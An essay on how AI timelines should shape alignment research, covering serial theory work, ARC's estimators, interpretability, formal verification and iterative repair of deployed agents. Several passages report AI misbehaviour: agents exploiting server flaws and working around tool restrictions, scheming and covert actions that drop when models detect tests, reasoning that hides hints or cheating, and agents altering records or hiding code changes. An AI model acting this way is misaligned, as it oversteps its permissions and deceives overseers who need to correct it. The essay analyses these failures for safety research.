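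This only works if five years of effort by a hundred people achieves as much as ten years by fifty. It doesn't for a project with a serial time of eight years, because a hundred people who start in year five will have nothing finished in year ten. If ten of the hundred start at once, the project can be ready in time, but that leaves ten fewer people to prepare for the early case during the first five years. Under the square-root rule used above, ninety people produce about 95% as much as a hundred, so preparation for the early case falls by roughly 5%. At even odds, starting the long project is worthwhile if its result would be worth more than 5% of everything the hundred would achieve for the early case. If the chance of a late arrival is only 20%, the threshold rises to about 20%, which some projects would meet but many would not.

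The serial objection holds only for projects with a long serial time. Much of what people call long-timeline work can wait. A report on the best tax policy for 2038, for example, has a serial time of perhaps a year, and someone writing it in 2036 will know far more than someone writing it now. Forethought gives examples of work that can't wait, such as building a community of AI safety researchers in China, or backing candidates for junior office who could hold senior office ten years later.

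The short-timelines side also replies that AI labour may shorten even long projects. If funders in 2034 can hire thousands of competent AI researchers, a research programme that would take eight years if it began in 2026 might take one. This is a good reason not to start some research early, especially work that is mostly thinking, coding and running cheap experiments. AI labour helps much less when a project has to wait for elections, for people to build careers, for factories to be built, or for effects on people to appear. The argument also assumes that people can trust the AI researchers before the work on making them trustworthy is complete.

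How far to hedge also depends on what others are doing. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to guard against an early arrival. He thinks professionals already working on AI risk hedge strongly against it, and may even be betting on it, though he admits that the full range of their work is hard to see. Advice to do more about an early arrival could therefore suit a ministry but not a safety organisation.

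People who share a forecast should still choose different work. An engineer on an AI company's safety team should mostly prepare for an early arrival, because the engineer's influence may be gone by 2035, when another company or country could be ahead. A student who would need six years to become useful loses little by aiming at the 2030s. Funders should pay now for projects that have to start now, and keep a reserve for work that agents or better information will make cheaper. Unlike a researcher's hours, money can be saved for 2033, but it will not buy a trained inspector or a tested institution on short notice. People and money will move later only if somebody notices the change in time, so funders need to agree on triggers in advance, meaning measurable events that set off stated actions.

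## Alignment research that needs many years in sequence

Some alignment researchers think their field faces delays because some ideas can be developed only after others. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on alignment theory, illustrated this with hypothetical numbers in *a note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Working in parallel, 180 people could do 900 of them in five years. The other 100 fall into four parallel pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If the AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

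Soares offered the model only as a simplification, and nobody knows the real numbers. Taken literally, it would make a slow decade useless, since ten years is too short for any of the 25-year pieces. His more useful rule of thumb is that research close to observation is easy to divide, because many people can observe today's models at the same time, while research that depends on having the right concepts is hard to divide. In the worst case, a field has to wait for a generation that grew up with a half-finished framework and is young enough to replace it, which Soares thinks happened in quantum physics. *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* lists two more of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

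One reader objected that all these cases come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when a country assigns many people to it, as in wartime. Another answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody has worked out how to do it even in principle. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, adds that researchers who wait until dangerous systems exist will see the failures more clearly but may still not know how to fix them. The fix might require discarding the whole design while rivals are racing to finish.

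### A mathematical theory of goals and agency

Researchers in agent foundations try to define mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal, reason about itself or accept correction. The work needs a few mathematicians willing to spend years on questions that do not yet have an agreed form, and it needs almost no computing power.

Work on off switches shows why some alignment research must be done in sequence. A machine that maximises a score has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it scores nothing afterwards. One fix is to make it indifferent by giving it the same expected score whether or not it is switched off. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, found that an indifferent machine also has no reason to keep its off switch working, or to put one in any machine it designs. Anyone who wants a better fix must first define what accepting correction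 means, then prove that some design has that property. Only then can an engineer try to train for it.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought the theory closer to real systems. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices. The more capable the agent, the more accurate its model has to be. The theorem does not cover the agent's goals, which are harder to recover because many different goals can produce the same behaviour.

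The idealised agents in these theorems may have little in common with trained networks, and a theorist can work for years without seeing evidence of the mismatch. Soares thinks this research deserves far more effort but is too pessimistic about it to want humanity to rely on it. The work also offers little early value, because a definition can't protect anyone until it is finished.

### Estimating behaviour without running the network

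Developers usually find out how often a model misbehaves by running it many times and counting. A fault that occurs once in a million runs takes about a million runs to find, and a model that behaves well only during tests may never show the fault there. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, wants to calculate the failure rate from the network itself. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that this line of research has between one and ten full-time staff.

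A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. ARC's method starts with the weights and a mathematical description of the inputs. It calculates the averages and correlations of the values in one layer, along with further statistics called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. It then uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output.

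Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that ARC's method needs less computation than sampling for wide networks with random weights. For a network with n neurons per layer and an acceptable squared error of ε², sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. ARC's best method takes about n/ε² operations, fewer by a factor of n, provided the user wants an error no larger than about 1/n². The proof assumes simpler neurons than the usual ones, and the number of operations rises faster with the number of layers than it does for sampling. In tests with the usual neurons, 256 to a layer and four hidden layers, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer, and rare events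 matter most for safety.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything yet, to the base case of a proof by induction. The step to trained networks is still to come, and it looks long. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks that remain unexplained although each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while the largest models have trillions. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, states openly which parts of the research are ready.

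| What ARC needs | State in June 2026 | How far the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling on typical networks | Working for simple ones | Very well: each academic can take a different kind of network |
| A way to spot structure as training adds it, and to use it in the estimate | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands | Poorly until somebody finds good toy examples |
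| A way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot | A set of bounded questions, mostly untouched | Poorly for now, because newcomers need too much background |
| A mathematical score for good behaviour | The most neglected part, with tests years away | Poorly, because few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field |

The part of the programme that has succeeded is also the easiest to divide, and the remaining parts depend on ideas that ARC does not have. The plan also has an unusual deadline. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a finished network might be just as unreadable. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each structure as it forms. If that is the only way to understand a network, the tools must be ready before a company starts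 training the dangerous model, which could be many months before anyone uses it.

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned to run it in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants a backup. ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

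Those are small numbers, but the team is small too. Christiano also thinks if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. A funder who pays for the first year might then have good grounds for stopping or continuing. Agency theory offers no comparable early evidence of whether it will work.

### Explaining a whole network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer how a network computes its answers. The most ambitious goal is to explain everything the network does. Researchers need a model whose weights they can inspect, a large body of text to run through it and, increasingly, AI agents to do the inspecting. They first choose which parts to study, and a bad choice spoils all the later steps. They then describe each part, trace how the parts combine, and check that the explanation leaves out nothing important.

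For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that individual neurons were the wrong unit to study. The famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading explanation, called superposition, a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead.

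Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misinterpreted that evidence. He now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share (Newsroom America, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). For *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he retrained the image model with ordinary design improvements developed since the original. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained version. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative outputs are counted separately, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood.

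Many of the odd cases arise because neurons come to detect more things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letter pair "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think the things it detects were unrelated.

Anthropic's evidence is a useful check because it comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

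If these findings hold for the largest models, researchers could skip the second model and start describing neurons right away. That would replace a step that might have taken years of theory with one that more computing power can speed up, since thousands of agents could each describe a different neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, agents wrote the descriptions. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text.

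The later steps are still hard. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of a single answer therefore gets longer as models grow. Knowing what each neuron does may also reveal little about deception, which, as the Alignment Research Center points out, would come from how the parts interact.

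According to Newsroom America, Jacob Hilton of ARC says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He and Cammarata can both be right, because naming a part is much easier than explaining a computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture.

Even a partial explanation is of some use. Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviour in altered models, though trained classifiers were usually better at detecting harmful text. Yet the big laboratories are moving away from full explanation just as it looks more feasible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December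 2025. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it has real misbehaviour to investigate. That is reasonable if capable agents are close, but if they take another decade, it would leave the long-term work of full explanation to universities, small companies and their funders.

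### Written specifications and machine-checked proofs

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), under which developers would prove that a system is safe before relying on it. They would need a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI affects, a specification of what must never happen there, and a verifier that checks the proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines whose possible uses include energy networks. The work has to be done in order, because developers can't write a rule about overloaded power lines until the model includes power lines, or prove that a controller obeys the rule until they have both the model and the rule.

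A network with two neurons is enough to show what such a proof involves. Its input x is a patient's test result, from 0 to 1, and its output y is a drug dose:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the rule is that the dose must not exceed 1.5. The simplest method passes the whole range of inputs through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The dose is h₁ − h₂, so the method can prove only that it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. In fact, the dose always stays between 0 and 1, well within the limit, because it is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2x − (2x − 1) = 1 beyond that.

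The bound is loose because it combines values that can't occur together. The bound of 2 combines h₁ = 2, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be 0.5 or less. Splitting the input range into quarters and checking each one separately lowers the upper bound to 1.5, which is just enough to prove the rule.

Cutting the input space into boxes stops working as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, dividing each input's range into four gives 4¹⁰ boxes, or about a million. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which gives about 10⁴⁷² boxes.

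Extra layers also loosen the bounds. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, and half the weights into each are +1/16 and half are −1/16. In normal use most of the positive and negative contributions cancel, so the values stay about the same size from layer to layer. The interval method has to cover the case where nothing cancels. If each input to the layer lies between 0 and 1, the method bounds the totals between −8 and 8, or between 0 and 8 once negative totals are set to zero. Each layer therefore makes the range eight times as wide, and four layers make it 4,096 times as wide. Better methods keep track of which values occur together, but they need more computing power. ARC avoids the problem by estimating typical behaviour, which gives no guarantee about the worst case.

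A more practical approach is to prove things about what an AI produces, such as a program for controlling a power grid, rather than about the network that wrote it. Even that used to take a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines, had taken about 20 person-years, including building the tools. AI has since become very good at writing the proofs themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

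When proofs are easy to produce, the main obstacles are the model and the rule. A verifier can show that the dose stays below 1.5, but not that 1.5 is safe for a particular patient. Engineers may well be able to write adequate rules for power lines and drug pumps, but an agent that runs a company's correspondence would need a rule about not deceiving or harming people, and nobody knows how to state that mathematically. A commenter on Soares's note argued that whether a system is aligned isn't the kind of question a deductive proof can settle. The missing rule is also the mathematical score for good behaviour that ARC needs, so the lack of it could hold up both programmes.

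### Whether AI will soon do this research

If AI agents can do all this in 2033, there is much less reason to start in 2027. That is easy to imagine after the mathematics of 2026. AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, from October, reports the reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She said the proof uses a completely new construction, so speed alone can't explain its success.

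People had already stated all of these problems precisely, in Riemann's case in 1859. Much of alignment theory has no comparably precise problems to hand over. The Alignment Research Center says it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimate it wants. It also wants to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that goal into a well-defined conjecture.

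To illustrate a mechanistic estimate, ARC considered what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. The estimate treats the answers for different numbers as unrelated, an assumption that ARC said would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved five months later, so ARC's assumption now has a proof, but the proof did not make the definition of "mechanistic" any clearer.

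A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition captures what people care about. If Cammarata is right about superposition, interpretability researchers spent years getting better at separating features that mostly weren't mixed together, and their measures of progress didn't reveal this. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

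AI may still become good at choosing definitions. Inventing a new construction is a similar skill, and when proofs take little effort, researchers can find out much faster what a definition implies. Suppose a theory goes through ten definitions, one after another, and each takes ten months of mathematics and two months of argument over whether it is the right idea. If AI makes the mathematics instant, ten years of work take 20 months. If the argument takes up half of each year, they take five years. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the general point that the benefit of extra research labour is limited by how well the work can be divided and combined. Christiano also expects that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" for a while, and that people may struggle to understand an AI's solution quickly enough to trust it.

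The most direct experiment on automated alignment research supports the objection more strongly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, ran them and kept those that scored well. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and the best of the agents' methods beat theirs.

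The usual defence of slow theoretical work is that AI systems doing research will need somewhere to start. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research programme gives people something to direct those systems towards. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If that is right, even an unfinished theory of agency could be useful, because people could turn it into good instructions for AI systems.

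Chen and colleagues found that agents that started from human researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started without them. But these agents could use benchmarks to check whether an idea worked, and a research programme without agreed definitions has no such benchmarks. The experiment is therefore good evidence against doing measurable work early, but weak evidence about work that nobody can yet measure.

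One reader of the essay guessed that short timelines still make long research ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems. Another warned that AI companies may keep most of their computing power for their own projects, so a research programme that their leaders don't respect might never get any.

These points suggest that theorists should concentrate early on stating their problems and describing what a good solution would look like. Agents can use both, and people can use the description to catch bad answers. Theorists should leave large software projects until engineering is cheaper. They also need to explain their work to people at the AI companies, who may decide which research programmes the agents pursue.

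### Whether a new kind of AI would make it useless

Descriptions of individual neurons will become outdated fastest, since each new model has new neurons. The methods used to produce them should last longer. Cammarata reports similar patterns in a 2014 image model and in language models with trillions of parameters, despite their very different designs. But in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished designs. testingthewaters also suspects that the findings may stop applying if fully recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in at each step, become standard.

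Specifications should stay useful for much longer. A rule about overloaded power lines does not depend on what kind of AI writes the control program, and a verifier can check a proof regardless of what produced it. Agency theory should also still apply if AI designs change, but largely because it is only loosely connected to any particular system.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) falls in between. Its central conjecture, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle, covers every kind of network, but ARC has to build a separate estimator for each kind. Christiano doubts that the designs will change much. In 2016, before the transformer existed, he described how an AI built from large neural networks might work, and he thinks the description fits the systems of 2026 well. He expects smaller changes between now and superhuman AI than there have been since 2016. However,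 he is judging his own forecast, and a full decade leaves more room for surprises than the few years he has in mind. ARC could guard against one such surprise at little expense by asking an academic to build an estimator for recurrent networks now, before anyone depends on them.

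## Alignment research that learns from agents in use

Most alignment work at AI companies starts with something an existing agent did wrong, rather than with a theory. Developers release an agent or use it themselves, watch for failures, look for the causes, change the training and test the new version. Then they release that version and look for further failures.

This work is very useful early on, because every repair that works helps users immediately. But its steps have to happen in order, and the time this takes is easy to overlook. A company can hire more people for each step, but it can't look for the cause of a failure before the failure happens, or see how well a repair works in use before making it.

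### A case from 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. It publishes small incidents like these although state laws require reports only of serious ones.

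The failures took a long time to notice. In one July case, which Fortune and The Business Times covered in October, the agency concerned called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Developers have to search for such failures, because nobody has a reason to look when a model finishes its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes one such search. Automated monitors read the records of recent tests and found several badly configured test environments that models had made use of.

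Anthropic's September assessment of some earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents is a good example of how to look for a cause. One possible explanation was that the model thought it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, and let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief about its surroundings can't be the whole explanation.

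The first fixes were quick. Anthropic built a filter that stops a model when it tries to break out of a test, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Neither fix changes what the model is inclined to do. Changing that takes new training, and nobody can be confident the training worked until the next model has been in use for a while.

### More cycles for each gain in capability

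Suppose a full cycle takes six months. Developers will go through twenty cycles before capable agents arrive if that takes ten years, but only four if it takes two. The total gain in capability is the same, so in each cycle developers have to handle, on average, a twentieth of it in the slow case and a quarter in the fast one.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that progress from today's agents to capable ones introduces 200 kinds of failure at an even rate, and that each cycle repairs half of those present. In the slow case, progress takes 20 cycles, so ten new kinds appear in each and the backlog levels off at ten. In the fast case, it takes four cycles, so fifty appear in each and about 47 remain at the end. Developers repair the same share of failures per cycle in both cases, but in the fast one they reach capable agents with nearly five times as many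 known problems.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that each cycle takes six months. If progress is fast because AI does much of the research, AI may speed up the repairs too. Chen and colleagues found that agents can already beat experienced researchers at reducing well-defined kinds of bad behaviour. To fit twenty cycles into two years, developers would have to finish one about every five weeks, which doesn't sound impossible for the searching, retraining and testing.

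The wait for failures to appear is harder to shorten. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks will happen about ten times a day if customers give the agent ten million tasks a day. A company that keeps the agent to itself and runs 10,000 tasks a day would see it about once in a hundred days. Some failures also take a fixed amount of time to appear. An agent that makes small errors in a firm's accounts may do no visible harm until the end of the financial year.

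Ord raises a related concern in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could deprive society of smaller harms to learn from. He doubts that AI systems improving their successors will cause an explosion in capabilities, but he finds it credible enough to worry about. People had muskets before machine guns, he says, and the first cars were slow and few, so society could learn from small harms before facing large ones. If AI research sped up fivefold, the model released in 2027 might be the one that would otherwise have come out in 2032. Society would skip the models in between, one of which might have caused havoc that it could manage and learn from.

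Ord takes the figure of five years' progress in one year from the researcher Tom Davidson, and says it is guesswork. At that rate, developers working in six-month cycles would have two cycles for progress that would normally have taken ten. Ord also expects such a speed-up to help capabilities research more than alignment research. If so, the cycles would not shorten enough to make up for the faster progress.

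Of the three kinds of slow decade, slow progress in capabilities suits the cycle best. Slow adoption is worse, since models keep improving in the laboratory while fewer agents are in use and failing in small ways. A deliberate pause could be very useful even if it came late, provided that people kept using the existing agents. In the model above, three more cycles with no new failures would take eighteen months and cut the fast case's backlog from 47 to about six.

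### Measuring reliability

Most test scores show how often a model gets a task right on one attempt, but someone who hands payroll over to an agent needs to know whether the agent will get it right every month. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) has 136 groups of four questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a group differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

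The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%.

| Model | Correct on one try | All sixteen attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all sixteen attempts at a question right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it mostly fails the same few questions on every attempt. These consistent failures are better for the cycle than random ones because developers can reproduce them. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from answers that changed between attempts.

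Even repeatable failures are easy to miss. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while all 18 made only 11 errors in total on the other three. A developer who tested only one of those three would probably conclude that the models could do the task.

The table also shows fast improvement. The failure rate on the strict measure fell by about half both from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 and from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the test uses single questions rather than long tasks, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed.

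Results for agents are less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks was finding information with a web browser and files, and the other was serving airline customers, including changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the information tasks.

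Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of results on a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If its success rate rises from 20% to 80%, its score stays at 0.36. The formula keeps reliability apart from ability, whereas the Google measure goes up when either improves. An employer would care more about the Google kind of number. The Princeton kind is better for working out what still needs repair. (Kapoor and Narayanan, the authors of *AI as Normal Technology*, both worked on the Princeton study, and the result fits their expectation of slow adoption.)

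The details give some reason for optimism about the cycle. Recent agents broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. But they were barely more consistent, and they were not reliably better at telling their own successes from their failures. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the two qualities that improved. If so, the other two may improve once developers start measuring them.

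But the tests also have to be right. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were, because correct answers were sometimes marked wrong. A company that trained its agent against that score would have been correcting for overconfidence that came partly from errors in the test.

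High reliability takes many trials to demonstrate. An agent that fails each task with probability f completes N independent tasks without failing with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, which is below 5% when f is more than about 3/N. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is 99.9% reliable therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.99% takes about 30,000. Because the runs can happen in parallel, money and computing power can shorten this step almost without limit. The extra years are more useful for fixing agents between rounds of measurement.

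### Training against deception

Developers can eventually count an unreliable agent's mistakes, but a scheming agent, which pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other aim, has a reason to hide the evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an attempt, made with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to train models not to scheme.

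The researchers could not observe scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this in the tests. The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbade covert actions and strategic deception. They also required the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations and, if it could not comply, to refuse and raise the problem with people.

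They tested whether the lesson carried over to new situations using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these evaluations separately, with different methods. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is to claim that some code works when it doesn't. The rate of deception in these conversations fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. In Karpathy's terms, the training gained about one and a half nines in the constructed tests and a third of a nine in the realistic ones. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods, and OpenAI does not fully understand the gap.

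One possible reason is that the models could detect when they were being tested, and did so more often after the training than before. To check whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test, and rarer when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they detect a test.

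OpenAI compares this to punishing a person for cheating, who may become honest or may just become more careful not to get caught. For most faults, developers can keep training until the bad behaviour disappears. But when deception disappears, the training may have worked or the model may have learned to hide it better. The two models and their rates are long out of date, but nobody has resolved that ambiguity. I think a test that distinguishes the two outcomes would be the most useful result of a slow decade in this area.

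### Keeping the reasoning readable

The researchers could do the editing experiment only because the models reasoned in ordinary language. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, lets developers see a plan before the agent carries it out and look for motives after a failure. Without extra work, it imperfectly reveals some of what interpretability researchers are trying to learn by studying the network itself.

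How far anyone can trust the model's written reasoning is a separate question. The editing experiment shows that this text influences what the model does at least some of the time. Google's exam suggests the same for some tasks. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% to 97.5%, so the text must have contributed to the answers. Its score on questions about images rose only from 67% to 70%, so mistakes such as miscounting mugs mostly happen before the model writes anything down.

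Other findings are worse. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. OpenAI researchers found in the same year that a model penalized for writing about cheating could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

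Readable reasoning can therefore provide strong evidence that a model plans to deceive someone, but only weak evidence that it doesn't. It will stay useful only if developers avoid training models to make their reasoning look good, and OpenAI urges developers to preserve readable reasoning until there are better ways to study scheming.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord argues for a stronger norm, under which companies would stop developing models whose reasoning people cannot read. He thinks developing a technique that improved performance but made reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful research ever done. He would rely on moral disapproval as well as rules. A century ago, many intellectuals assumed that people would redesign future generations as soon as they knew how. Scientists now have much of that knowledge, but almost nobody uses it, mainly because they came to think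 that doing so was wrong.

The comparison with human cloning makes the proposal look somewhat more promising than it is. Few companies would earn much from cloning people, but a model that reasons in compressed, unreadable form might be cheaper to run than its rivals, and outsiders would struggle to tell that a company had switched to one. Ord would reply that people sometimes give up an advantage because they think it is right, as men did when they shared the vote with women. AI companies also already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning, so the norm would have some support from the start.

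The norm of keeping reasoning readable has the best case in this section for an early start. It helps immediately if agents arrive soon. It also probably gets stronger the longer companies follow it, so waiting until 2034 would lose ten years of habit. Readable reasoning would also be much harder to restore once every leading product depended on something else.

### Where the cycle breaks

More cycles help only if each one removes real failures. Models that recognise tests undermine the last step of each cycle, and this problem is likely to grow, because OpenAI found that ordinary capability training also makes models better at recognising tests. More realistic tests should help, though Anthropic's sensible decision to cut off live internet access makes its tests less realistic. Using records of real incidents may also help. Anthropic's edited transcript began with a real event, which should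 make it harder for a model to dismiss as a test.

Some failures never enter the cycle. Users report an agent that deletes their files, but rarely one that flatters them into a bad decision. In case studies of newer failures, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, all of which make it less likely that anyone will notice what the agent did.

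Over many cycles, this increases the share of remaining failures that are hidden. Suppose an agent starts with 90 visible kinds of failure and ten hidden ones, and its developers repair half of the remaining visible kinds in every cycle. After four cycles, about six visible kinds are left, so people are still regularly reminded that something is wrong. After twenty, almost no visible kinds are left, but all ten hidden kinds remain. The agent is safer after the slow decade, but its spotless record would persuade most people to trust it with more than they should.

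Repairs can also remove a symptom without removing its cause. Anthropic tested models in invented scenarios where they could resort to blackmail, and later reported substantial progress on those tests. The newer case studies came after that progress, so those results evidently did not mean that models had stopped acting against their users' instructions in general.

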